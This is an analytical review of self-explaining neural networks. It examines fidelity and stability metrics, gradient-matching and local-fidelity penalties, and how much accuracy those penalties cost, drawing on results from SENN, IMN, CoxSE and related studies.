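The result of this test depends both on whether the model learned the function and on whether its scores describe the model. *OpenXAI (2022)* cites the objection that models trained on the benchmark's synthetic data may not follow the known effects. The earlier network that computes 7x₁ instead of x₁ + 3x₂ would fail with faithful scores (7, 0) and pass with unfaithful scores (1, 3). Also computing the trained model's gradient separates errors in learning from errors in the scores, and takes one backward pass per output.

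In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used a decision tree as the model because they could derive perfectly faithful explanations for it. They used synthetic images to check whether existing fidelity measures rated these explanations as perfectly faithful, and concluded that the field needs new measures.

Sarpong and Commey describe another check, which replaces a model's weights with random numbers to see whether the explanation changes. It catches some post-hoc methods whose images mostly reproduce the outlines of the input. It isn't much use for self-explaining models, because the randomised network also outputs the scores, so they will almost certainly change.

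### Measuring stability

The local Lipschitz estimate comes from a search for

max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ over all x′ within a distance ε of x

For a SENN, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for x′ by following the gradient of this ratio, as in a search for an adversarial example. LIME can't be differentiated, so they use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios found so far and uses it to choose the next x′ to try. Each explanation takes time to compute, so they allow 40 tries for LIME and 200 for SHAP and the other post-hoc methods.

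A search can miss the worst point, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate. The gradient search used for SENN is probably more thorough, which puts SENN at a disadvantage in comparisons. LIME's random sampling can instead make its estimate too high. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.01, two inputs 0.0001 apart can show a ratio of 100 from sampling noise alone.

Another reason SHAP is hard to compare with a SENN is that its scores are contributions, while a SENN's are slopes. For the linear model 3x, a SENN's score is always 3, so its stability estimate is 0. The SHAP value is 3 times the difference between x and its average, so its estimate is 3, even though both explanations are exactly right.

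The estimate also depends on the radius ε. For the function sin(10x), with relevance scores equal to its slope, the estimate at x = 0 is 5 for a radius of 0.01, 46 for 0.1 and 72 for 0.314. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a radius of 0.1 in their companion study, and write that no single value of the estimate is ideal for every application.

Rescaling is a more serious problem. If we multiply the features by c and divide the scores by c, every contribution and prediction stays the same. But the numerator of the ratio shrinks by a factor of c and the denominator grows by the same factor, so the estimate falls by a factor of c². With c = 10, an estimate of 2 becomes 0.02. For raw features, this is a change of units, which a fixed scaling of the data prevents. But a model that learns its features can rescale them during training and look more stable without being any easier to interpret.

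*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses percentage changes in both the scores and the inputs. Applied to h, this removes the effect of rescaling, but a score that goes from 0.01 to 0.02 then counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2. Agarwal and colleagues also argue that explanations should change when the model's behaviour does, so in another version they divide by the change in the output. That doesn't work for sin(10x), whose slope can reverse between two points with the same output. Comparing the change in the scores with the change in the gradient would be more direct, because equal changes would show that the variation comes from the function.

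Scores that are the same for every input still get a perfect value on all of these versions. They also get one on Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the scores within a given radius of the input. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the constant explanation vacuous.

For features such as a person's sex, tiny changes make no sense. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore also compute the ratio using only real data points within the distance ε, as they did for COMPAS with a test set of about 600 people. This is quick and needs no search, but it can't detect changes between the points. If the data for sin(10x) are 0.628 apart, which is one full wave, the slope is the same at every point and the estimate is zero. In a table with many columns, a row may have no neighbour within ε.

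*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures stability as the average cosine similarity between the SHAP values of texts with the same label. Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the scores, but constant scores again get the best possible value. Two positive film reviews can also praise completely different things, so their explanations need not match. On one set of test reviews, the language model RoBERTa scored 0.20 for stability and the older BERT 0.11. Yet hiding the five highest-scoring words lowered the predicted probability by only 0.0025 for RoBERTa, against 0.0199 for BERT. Sakib and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in RoBERTa's case, so this is at most a hint that stability and faithfulness can diverge in practice.

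### Pointing at the right place

With medical images, researchers often check whether an explanation highlights the part an expert would look at. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether a training penalty that improves this also improves faithfulness. They used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients with three types of tumour, and trained the same image classifier with and without the penalty. The explanations were heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that uses gradients to weight the outputs of a late layer. The penalty trains the classifier so that cropping or flipping a scan crops or flips its heatmap in the same way. It doesn't use the radiologists' outlines of the tumours.

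| | Without penalty | With penalty | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Probability as important pixels return (insertion) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Probability as important pixels disappear (deletion) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Removal of whole regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |
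| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |

Both measures of location improved, but of the three removal-based measures of faithfulness, one improved, one worsened and one was unchanged. The changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the typical variation of 0.06 to 0.07 between the five splits of the data. Akter and colleagues therefore showed only that better location is no evidence of better faithfulness, not that faithfulness stayed the same. They used one dataset and one random seed, and didn't measure the consistency of the heatmaps, which the penalty targets. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a faithful heatmap might well have to highlight those parts.

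This classifier doesn't use its heatmaps to make predictions, so the numbers don't carry over to self-explaining models, but the same argument applies to them. A self-explaining model with a free intercept could put all its scores on the tumour and use the intercept to predict from the rest of the scan. Its explanations would look excellent to a radiologist and score perfectly on location.

### Which measures detect which failure

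Each failure needs a measure that the faulty scores can't satisfy.

| Failure | Not detected by | Detected by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False scores with the right sum, such as (7, 0) | Setting scores to zero | Infidelity for small steps in one feature at a time |
| Constant wrong scores with a free intercept | Any of the stability measures | Infidelity for small steps in one feature at a time |
| Scores that equal rapidly changing slopes, as for sin(10x) | Infidelity for tiny steps | Local Lipschitz estimate, or infidelity for larger steps |
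| Scores that hold only along lines between data points, such as (4, 0) for x₁ + 3x₂ when x₁ = x₂ | Infidelity for steps towards other data points | Infidelity for small steps in one feature at a time |
| Apparent stability from rescaled features | Ordinary Lipschitz estimate | Lipschitz estimate after standardising |
| Faithful scores for a model that learned the wrong function | Infidelity and stability measures | Prediction error on new data, or known effects |

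Standardising here means dividing each feature by its standard deviation and multiplying its score by the same number, which cancels any factor c.

For raw features, a reasonable evaluation would therefore report four things about the same trained model: its prediction error on new data, its infidelity for tiny steps, its infidelity for steps as large as the changes users care about, and its standardised Lipschitz estimate. A control with perfect stability would also help. We can create one by replacing each feature's score with its average over the dataset and adjusting the intercept for each input so that the predictions don't change. If the model's own scores don't have clearly lower infidelity than these constant ones, computing new scores for every input has little point.

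## Do the penalties improve the explanations?

The best way to test a penalty is to train the same model with and without it, on data where we know the features' true effects. Hammer and colleagues did this for local fidelity regularisation. The evidence for the gradient-matching penalty is older and weaker. Most of it comes from comparing a penalised model with entirely different models, or from checking the scores only against the model that produced them.

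### Tests with a known answer

Hammer and colleagues trained an IMN on the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. It predicted well, but its scores at the test point were close to zero. They also trained the same network with local fidelity regularisation, and repeated the comparison with TabResNet, a more complex network with shortcuts between its layers.

| At the test point | True value | Plain network | Plain network, penalised | TabResNet | TabResNet, penalised |
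| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 | 0.702 | 0.904 |
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.967 |

In the plain network, the penalty brought both scores to within 2% of the true slopes. The prediction hardly changed. The numbers in the table give 0.590 without the penalty and 0.601 with it, and the true value is 0.604. TabResNet's second score also became almost exact, but its first stayed 15% too low.

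This result comes from one training run per model and one test point, and the point is favourable. We expect the penalty to bring the scores closer to the slopes near the centre of the data than further out, and only about 6% of points from this distribution are closer to the centre than the test point. An average over all 500 test points would have been more convincing.

Still, the result casts doubt on the heart-recording scores that Thambawita and colleagues had called faithful four months earlier, because they trained their IMN without this penalty. Three of them also co-wrote the June paper. Nobody has shown that the weights in the heart model collapsed. Hammer and colleagues list heart recordings as a future use of their penalty.

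Their larger test uses XAI-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues with three artificial datasets. The target is a linear function of the features in one dataset, a smooth non-linear function in another, and a step-like "piecewise" function in the third. The next table shows the correlation between the scores and the benchmark's exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, averaged over ten random seeds. The FT-Transformer is a transformer adapted for tabular data, and NODE is a network built from smooth decision trees.

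| Correlation with Shapley values, without → with the penalty | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabResNet | 0.88 → 0.89 | −0.03 → −0.04 | 0.34 → 0.81 |
| Plain network | 0.23 → 0.88 | 0.06 → 0.06 | −0.13 → −0.02 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.10 → 0.75 |
| NODE | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.11 → −0.01 | −0.08 → 0.20 |

The improvement is larger than the uncertainty in four of the twelve cases: the plain network on linear data, and the other three networks on piecewise data. Three of the remaining cases already matched LIME's 0.89, so they had no room to improve. We can learn little about the penalty from the non-linear dataset, because the measure doesn't seem to work there. Even SHAP, applied to an ordinary TabResNet, scored only 0.09 on it.

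The paper's main text covers only TabResNet, and the other three networks are in an appendix. The improvement from 0.34 to 0.81 is real, but it is one of the best results in the table. The plain network did very well in the two-feature test, but its scores on piecewise data remained unrelated to the Shapley values even with the penalty.

For gradient matching, the closest equivalent is the work on survival analysis by Alabdallah and colleagues. They generated 50,000 artificial patients with three features and tried three formulas for the log-risk:

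- 0.44x₀ + 0.66x₁ + 0.88x₂
- 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂²
- 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂² + 3x₀x₁

Their model, CoxSE, is a SENN with the gradient-matching penalty and an L1 penalty. They compared it with four other models. Cox regression is linear, DeepSurv is an ordinary network that they explained with SHAP, and CoxNAM is a neural additive model, which runs a separate small network on each feature and adds up the outputs. CoxSENAM is a hybrid that computes each feature's score from that feature alone and uses the same penalties as CoxSE.

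For each model, they averaged the absolute values of the explanations over many patients and compared the result with the formula. CoxSE ranked the features correctly, but a random ranking of three features would be right one time in six. The comparison also leaves out CoxSE without its penalty, so it shows that a penalised model can get the ranking right, but not that the penalty is the reason.

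Scores can also rank the features correctly and still have large errors. CoxSE has no intercept, so at the point (1, 1, 1) its contributions must add up to the log-risk, which is 6 under the second formula. The true slopes are 6, 4 and 2. The natural scores are 3, 2 and 1, which are in the right order, but each is half the true slope. The gradient-matching penalty favours 4, 2 and 0 instead, because they are the closest to the slopes among all scores that add up to 6. Those scores give the third feature no effect.

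On the linear data, CoxNAM was the only model that predicted as well as the others but got the ranking wrong. Alabdallah and colleagues conclude that adding up one term per feature doesn't guarantee valid explanations, and that this shows the penalties are important. A simpler explanation is that in a neural additive model, one feature's network can output 5 more and another's 5 less without changing any prediction, so the average size of a contribution is partly arbitrary. The hybrid can't do this because it multiplies each score by the feature, so the contribution is always zero when the feature is zero. Its better ranking may come from that multiplication rather than from the penalties.

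In another test with a known answer, only two of ten features affected the risk. Alabdallah and colleagues divided the total contribution of the two real features by that of the eight irrelevant ones. The hybrid did best. CoxNAM beat CoxSE on medium-sized datasets and roughly tied with it on very small and very large ones. A heavier L1 penalty helped the hybrid but made no visible difference to CoxSE, probably because CoxSE computes every score from all ten features, so the irrelevant features add noise to the real features' scores. However, the measure adds up contributions with their signs, so irrelevant contributions of 2 and −2 cancel, making the model look perfectly robust.

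### Agreement with the model

Hammer and colleagues' most striking numbers are for scaled infidelity, which compares the scores with the trained model's behaviour rather than with the true function.

| Scaled infidelity, without → with the penalty | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabResNet | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 3.95 → 0.13 |
| Plain network | 0.96 → 0.07 | 1.15 → 0.37 | 4.47 → 3.45 |
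| FT-Transformer | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.28 | 19.11 → 3.61 |
| NODE | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.84 → 0.55 | 3.12 → 2.34 |

The penalty never made the explanations worse, and on piecewise data the improvement exceeded the uncertainty for all four networks. Only TabResNet's infidelity came close to zero there. Without the penalty, the FT-Transformer's scores had an infidelity of 19.11 on the same data, more than twice the 8.81 of random scores for TabResNet.

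LIME's explanations of an ordinary TabResNet had an infidelity of 0.43 on non-linear data and 3.20 on piecewise data, and SHAP's had 1.61 and 4.38. Hammer and colleagues conclude that their method explains better than LIME, but I would put it differently because the two methods explain different models. If LIME's linear fit still has an infidelity of 3.20 on piecewise data, the ordinary TabResNet is probably too jagged there for any linear explanation to work well. The penalised model reaches 0.13 at least partly because training made its function smoother. That is a legitimate way to make a model explainable, but it may smooth away real steps in the data, and the paper gives no prediction errors for this benchmark. Applying LIME to the penalised model as well would have distinguished the effect of better scores from that of a simpler function.

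The measures that are further from the training objective than infidelity changed much less. On the correlation-based faithfulness measure and the two retraining measures, the methods' results mostly overlap. TabResNet's faithfulness on piecewise data fell from 0.76 to 0.72, which is within the uncertainty. There are exceptions, such as NODE on piecewise data, where faithfulness rose from 0.66 to 0.83. Monotonicity, one of the retraining measures, ranked random scores first on two of the three datasets, so it can't show whether the penalties improve the explanations.

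*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a penalty that trains image transformers to keep their post-hoc explanations consistent when a picture is transformed, for example by flipping it. The paper's measure of explanation stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 in one transformer and from 0.15 to 0.23 in a larger one. The explanations also located the object better, but this improvement was largest for the explanation method used in training and only partial for a gradient-based method.

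Hammer and colleagues also tested seven real tables, with 4 to 1,636 features. On all of them, infidelity quickly fell to near zero as the penalty weight increased. Nobody knows the true effects in these tables, so the result shows only that the scores predict the model's behaviour on test data, which they would do equally well if the model had become completely linear.

Alabdallah and colleagues used SHAP as a check on two real survival datasets, the cancer registry and a blood-test study of 7,874 people. They applied SHAP to each model and compared its ranking of the features with the model's own ranking. Since SHAP values are contributions measured from the average, they first converted the scores:

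Φᵢ = θᵢ(x)(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

CoxSE and the hybrid agreed with SHAP much better than CoxNAM did, but the paper describes subtracting an average only for those two models. For an additive model with independent features, subtracting each contribution's own average gives the SHAP value. If CoxNAM's contributions kept their arbitrary offsets, they would disagree with SHAP even if they were otherwise exactly right.

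Nowosadko and colleagues made a similar comparison for their phone-network model. For each feature, they took its contribution to the chosen action and subtracted its largest contribution to any other action. They grouped the results into clusters, averaged them, and compared the averages with three post-hoc methods. The averages correlated strongly with DeepLift and InputXGradient, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP.

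InputXGradient multiplies each feature by the gradient instead of the relevance score, so its results have to be similar to a SENN's contributions if the gradient-matching penalty works. The strong correlation therefore suggests that the penalty worked, though a model trained without it would have been a useful control. The paper doesn't explain the disagreement with GradientSHAP.

Nowosadko and colleagues also trained five models with different penalty weights and found that heavier penalties gave more clearly separated clusters. Such clusters make a model's behaviour easier to summarise, but unfaithful scores can form them too.

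### Stability

Most of the evidence in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 paper concerns stability. They compared SENN with seven post-hoc methods, including LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods, on handwritten digits, benchmark tabular datasets and COMPAS. SENN was "consistently and substantially" more stable than all seven by the paper's local Lipschitz estimate. They present the results as charts, with few numbers.

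The comparison favours SENN in one way, because SHAP and some of the other methods produce contributions instead of slopes. Comparing SENNs with different penalty weights avoids this problem. On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, heavier penalties gave more stable scores. On digits, the unpenalised model's explanations varied a lot between slightly altered copies of the same image and sometimes contradicted each other. A penalty weight of 0.0002 made them more consistent.

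Some of this gain may come from smaller scores. Halving all of a classifier's scores leaves its predicted class unchanged but lowers its confidence, and it halves both the Lipschitz estimate and the gradient-matching penalty. The penalty therefore favors smaller scores, and the resulting drop in the Lipschitz estimate looks like greater stability.

One example in the paper compares two people in the COMPAS data who differ only in whether they are listed as African American. Without the penalty, the model gave different explanations for its predictions about the two people, but with it, the explanations were consistent.

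This does not necessarily mean fairer treatment. Suppose both people get the same scores, including 0.5 for the feature that records race. That feature is 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so the sums still differ by 0.5 because of race alone. If the unpenalised model instead counted prior offences more heavily for Black defendants, different scores would be the faithful explanation, and a penalty that made them equal without changing the model would hide the problem. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how each model's prediction changed when the race feature was switched. The example also covers only one pair of people.

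Alabdallah and colleagues measured stability by the angle between two patients' explanations instead of the distance, because the scale of the output doesn't matter for ranking patients by risk. Shrinking the explanations therefore can't affect the measure. Cox regression was necessarily the most stable, because its coefficients are the same for every patient. CoxSE and the hybrid came next, ahead of CoxNAM and of DeepSurv explained with SHAP.

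They attribute the improvement to the gradient-matching penalty, but the penalty weights in their appendix make this doubtful. Cross-validation selected a weight of 0.5 for CoxSE on the linear data, where fixed scores fit perfectly and the penalty doesn't worsen the fit. On the other four datasets, it selected weights between 0.000003 and 0.00004. Such a small penalty may have had little influence on the scores, and the stability test did not include a version of CoxSE without the penalty. CoxNAM and SHAP are again at a disadvantage because they produce contributions.

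Alabdallah and colleagues write that as the weight of the penalty increases, the model becomes less flexible and finally linear. This fits the mathematics of a SENN without an intercept. The journal version of the paper, published in January 2026, reports the same main findings.

The stability results for the phone-network model are harder to use. Nowosadko and colleagues' Lipschitz estimate uses the change in the model's output instead of the change in the scores, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use. Like ExpO-Stability, it therefore counts steepness as instability. Nowosadko and colleagues also write that rewards fall as the penalty weight and the Lipschitz estimate increase. Taken literally, this would mean that heavier penalties came with less stability, although the penalty is meant to increase it.

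### An attempt to reproduce SENN

In a review published with the SENN paper, a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference objected that handwritten digits are an easy task and asked for tests on harder images. A later attempt to reproduce the results suggests that even the digits were difficult to explain. In 2020, Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and a fellow student in Amsterdam rebuilt SENN from scratch for a course project and described the outcome in a blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They had trouble finding any example whose explanation made sense, and the ones they found were not typical, so they concluded that good explanations were, in that sense, not reproducible.

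The students judged the explanations by eye and didn't measure faithfulness or stability, so their result doesn't contradict the Lipschitz estimates. They mainly complained about the features that the model learned from the images. Even perfectly faithful scores are useless to a reader if nobody can interpret the feature. The complaint applies less to tables, where the features are columns such as age.

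The students also report that the public SENN code seems to contain a major bug, so they started again from the paper. The post doesn't explain what the bug is or whether it affected the published results, and the students warn against dismissing the original findings because of one project.

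## How much accuracy do the penalties cost?

Researchers have reported effects ranging from a small drop in accuracy on handwritten digits to a small average gain on tabular data. Much of this variation comes from the weight of the penalty, and several researchers chose a weight that barely reduced accuracy.

### Where a conflict comes from

A penalty costs accuracy if it rules out functions that the model needs, and the cost grows with the weight λ. We can work this out for a SENN with one feature and no intercept that has to learn x² from two training points, x = 1 and x = −1. Suppose its score is bx, where b is the only parameter. The output is then bx², which is exactly right if b = 1. The slope of the output is 2bx, so it differs from the score by bx, which has the size |b| at both points. With the gradient-matching penalty, the loss is

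(1 − b)² + λ|b|

For λ between 0 and 2, the minimum is at b = 1 − λ/2.

| λ | b | Squared prediction error | Mismatch between slope and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The error grows with the square of the penalty weight λ, while the mismatch falls in proportion to λ. A weight of 0.1 adds almost no error but removes only 5% of the mismatch. Halving the mismatch adds a quarter of the error the model would make by always predicting zero. So if a study finds no loss of accuracy at a small weight, the penalty may have improved the scores only slightly.

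The conflict in this example comes from the missing intercept. With the intercept −x², the score 2x reproduces x² exactly and equals its gradient, so gradient matching need not reduce accuracy at any penalty weight. Neighbourhood penalties such as local fidelity regularisation penalise curvature with or without an intercept, so they should reduce accuracy most where the true function bends sharply, for example if a bank rejects everyone below a certain income.

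### Why accuracy can also rise

A flexible network can fit the random errors in its training data along with the real pattern, which makes it predict worse on new data. Fitting those errors usually takes many small bends in the learned function, and a penalty on curvature discourages such bends.

Hammer and colleagues tested local fidelity regularisation on the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the best achievable error is about 0.01. The penalty slightly raised the plain network's test error, from 0.0115 to 0.0118. It lowered the error of TabResNet, which is more flexible than such a simple function requires, from 0.0444 to 0.0244, removing more than half of the avoidable error. Each result comes from a single training run, but the pattern is what we would expect if the penalty helps mainly by preventing overfitting.

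Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also found that the gradient-matching penalty often improved predictions on COMPAS and the breast cancer data. They call this somewhat surprising and suggest that the penalty acts as extra regularisation. That makes sense for a SENN without an intercept, because the penalty pushes it towards a linear model, which has fewer ways to fit noise. The explanation is less convincing for a SENN with a free intercept, because the penalty then doesn't rule out any smooth function, even one that overfits badly.

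### Results for gradient matching

The clearest figures are for handwritten digits. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN classified 99.11% of the test digits correctly without the penalty and 98.7% with a penalty weight of 1, the largest they tried. The other weights gave accuracies in between. The model they used to illustrate their explanations reached 99.03%.

On the standard 10,000 test digits, a loss of 0.41 percentage points means about 130 mistakes instead of 89, an increase of almost half. This is more than we would expect from the choice of test digits alone. The difference between 99.11% and 99.03% is eight digits and could easily be due to chance.

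Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's other accuracy figures are for SENN at its default settings. On COMPAS, SENN reached 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. On small colour photographs, SENN reached 78.56%, which they describe as on par with regularised models of that size. These results show that a penalised SENN can predict reasonably well, but they don't show how the penalty affected accuracy, because the paper doesn't report an unpenalised SENN on either dataset.

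The Amsterdam students who rebuilt SENN report in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that their accuracies on digits and COMPAS were similar to the original paper's. They also found that accuracy fell as the penalty weight rose, with a "significantly larger" drop than in the original paper. Their post doesn't give the accuracy at each weight, so we can't tell how large the drop was.

One possible reason is that the same penalty weight can have different effects in two programs. A digit classifier has ten outputs, each with its own scores and slopes. If one program adds up the mismatch over the ten outputs and another averages it, a weight of 1 is ten times stronger in the first. The students wrote their own code from the paper's description, so they could easily have introduced such a difference. This is only a guess, and the original figures could also be too favorable.

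Other student projects don't establish how much the penalty lowers accuracy. Gandini and Genoni, in *Evaluating Explainable AI. A Comparative Study of SENN, IG, and LIME*, credit the Amsterdam code and report 98.9% on digits. That lies within Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's range, but the project's summary doesn't give the penalty weight. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, Edward Günther, Massimo Höhn and Carina Schnuck compared the original SENN with one that learns its features differently. They tried weights from 0.0001 to 1 on digits and small colour photographs and found comparable accuracies. They added a third version in a second post, *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, and again found similar accuracies. These comparisons don't show the penalty's effect, because all three models could become less accurate as the weight rises and still have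 similar accuracies at each weight.

For the phone network, Nowosadko and colleagues report slightly lower rewards for SENNs with a penalty weight of 0.001 than for an ordinary network. They think the penalty is the most likely cause, and rewards did fall further at larger weights. However, a SENN also has a different structure from an ordinary network, so the gap at 0.001 includes any reduction from computing the output from scores as well as the reduction from the penalty.

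### A penalty that was almost switched off

Alabdallah and colleagues conclude that their survival model CoxSE performs as well as DeepSurv, the ordinary network. They measure performance with the C-index, the percentage of comparable pairs of patients whose predicted risks are in the right order, where guessing gives 50. The next table also lists the penalty weight that cross-validation selected for CoxSE on each dataset.

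| Dataset | Cox regression | DeepSurv | CoxSE | Penalty weight in CoxSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial, linear | 67.67 | 67.68 | 67.68 | 0.5 |
| Artificial, squares | 50.07 | 75.30 | 75.29 | 0.000003 |
| Artificial, squares and an interaction | 50.01 | 77.92 | 77.93 | 0.00001 |
| Blood-test study | 78.33 | 78.45 | 78.57 | 0.00004 |
| Cancer registry | 80.05 | 84.35 | 84.37 | 0.00001 |

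CoxSE did as well as DeepSurv on every dataset, but it was trained with a substantial penalty only on the linear data. The results on the other four datasets mainly show that computing the output from scores doesn't reduce accuracy. They don't measure how much accuracy is lost by making those scores match the slopes.

As the penalty weight grows, CoxSE approaches Cox regression, a linear model, so the Cox regression column roughly shows the largest loss of accuracy to expect. An extreme penalty would lower accuracy by about 25 points on the artificial data with squares, where a linear model does no better than chance, by about 4.3 points on the cancer registry, and by only about a quarter of a point in the blood-test study. Someone who wanted stable explanations in the blood-test study could have chosen a weight much larger than 0.00004 and lost little accuracy.

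A model's structure can affect accuracy more than the penalty does. On the data with an interaction, the hybrid that computes each score from a single feature reached 70.93, seven points below CoxSE. CoxNAM, which has the same restriction but no gradient-matching penalty, reached 70.84, so the hybrid's lower accuracy comes from its inability to represent interactions.

### Results for neighbourhood penalties

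Lee and colleagues' method, ROLL, widens the regions where the gradient is constant. On handwritten digits, its moderate setting left accuracy at 98%, and its stronger setting lowered it to 97%. Results were similar for recordings of nine people speaking Japanese vowels. The regions were about four times as wide as with normal training at the same 98% accuracy, and about 20 times as wide at 97%. For the recordings, they tuned the method on the test data, so these accuracies are probably a little too high.

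Lee and colleagues decided in advance to report the model with the widest regions among those that lost one point of accuracy on validation data, so the one-point drop doesn't measure how much accuracy must be lost to get larger regions. If they had allowed two points, they would have reported a two-point loss and wider regions. Their more detailed results for digits show that accuracy gradually falls and the regions gradually grow as they strengthen the penalty.

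On larger photographs in 256 categories, accuracy was 80.7% without ROLL and 80.8% with it, a difference of about four photographs, given 15 test photographs per category. The correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 94.1% of photographs, up from 93.4%. ROLL made the gradients only slightly more stable on this dataset.

Hammer and colleagues make the strongest claim, that their penalty improves predictions on real tabular data. They measure performance with the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The last three datasets in the table come from a machine-learning competition.

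| Dataset | Features | Logistic regression | IMN without the penalty | IMN with the penalty | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | 20 | 0.784 | 0.794 | 0.784 | −0.010 |
| Software defects | 21 | 0.782 | 0.749 | 0.783 | +0.034 |
| Blood donation | 4 | 0.734 | 0.693 | 0.717 | +0.024 |
| Credit card approval | 14 | 0.915 | 0.918 | 0.932 | +0.014 |
| Christine | 1,636 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.752 | −0.035 |
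| Jasmine | 144 | 0.825 | 0.816 | 0.855 | +0.039 |
| Fabert | 800 | 0.913 | 0.895 | 0.905 | +0.010 |
| Average | | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.818 | +0.010 |

The penalty helped on five of the seven tables, but if gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of seven would be gains 23% of the time. The average gain is about as large as its standard error. The paper gives no error bars for individual tables, and some of these tables are small. If the credit-risk test set had 200 people, 60 of them bad risks, an AUROC near 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but a change of 0.01 would still be weak evidence of a real difference.

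The choice of tables may also have favoured the penalty. Hammer and colleagues picked tables on which standard methods do relatively poorly, and left out the largest ones because tuning every method on them would have taken too much computation. Overfitting is a serious risk on small, difficult tables, so extra regularisation is more likely to improve accuracy there. On the tables they left out, the same penalty might well have had no effect on accuracy or lowered it somewhat.

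Logistic regression averaged 0.820, slightly better than the penalised IMN, and its feature-relevance scores are faithful and stable without a penalty. Hammer and colleagues describe their model as competitive with the best methods, and it is, since CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, averaged only 0.829. But on these seven tables, someone who wanted explanations would have done no worse on average with the linear model. The main exception is Jasmine, where the penalised IMN scored 0.855 and logistic regression 0.825.

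All of these measures can also miss a penalty's effect on the predicted probabilities. Accuracy depends only on which class the model ranks first, and the AUROC and the C-index depend only on how it ranks cases. If a penalty halved all of a two-class model's sums, none of these measures would change, but a predicted probability of 0.9 would become 0.75. That change would matter to a doctor who uses the probability to decide on treatment. Since the gradient-matching penalty favours smaller scores, studies of it should report a measure of the probabilities, such as the prediction loss on test data.

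### Choosing the weight

The simplest approach is to choose the penalty weight that predicts best on validation data. CoxSE got its tiny weights this way. Cross-validation selects only for predictive accuracy, so wherever the penalty conflicts with accuracy, it will tend to make the weight very small, even if a larger weight would give better explanations with only a slight loss of accuracy. A model tuned this way will nearly always appear to have lost no accuracy to the penalty.

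*Hide&Seek* (2026) shows the same problem in a different penalty, which limits how many features a model uses for each input. Its experiments used artificial data in which the important features were known. For INVASE, one of the models compared, some penalty weights gave a high AUROC even though the model identified the important features poorly. Choosing the weight with the highest AUROC would have made INVASE's explanations worse than those the paper reports.

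A better approach is to decide how much accuracy we are willing to lose and then get the best explanations at that price, as Lee and colleagues did:

1. Train a model without the penalty and measure its accuracy on validation data.
2. Set an allowance, such as one percentage point.
3. Train models with many different weights, and discard those that lose more than the allowance.
4. Among the rest, choose the model with the best explanations.

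*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses a similar rule for a method that adds randomness to make its selection of features more stable. More randomness gives a stronger guarantee of stability but can reduce accuracy, so the user sets the largest acceptable loss. Such a rule lets everyone see how much accuracy is lost for the explanations. It needs enough validation data, because with 100 rows, one percentage point is a single row, and which models pass is a matter of chance. Lee and colleagues had 5,000 validation digits, so one point was 50 digits.

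Hammer and colleagues choose the weight γ with the average described earlier, which combines a performance measure D with the ratio R = I₀ / (I_γ + I₀) of infidelities without and with the penalty. The number α, 0.5 in their experiments, sets the importance of performance:

S = αD + (1 − α)R

Suppose we train four models and get the following results on validation data.

| γ | AUROC | Infidelity | R | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 0.9 |
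| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.860 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.890 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.883 | 0.793 |

For example, with γ = 5 and α = 0.5, R is 1/1.02 = 0.980 and S is (0.80 + 0.980)/2 = 0.890, the highest value in its column. With α = 0.9, the best choice is γ = 1.

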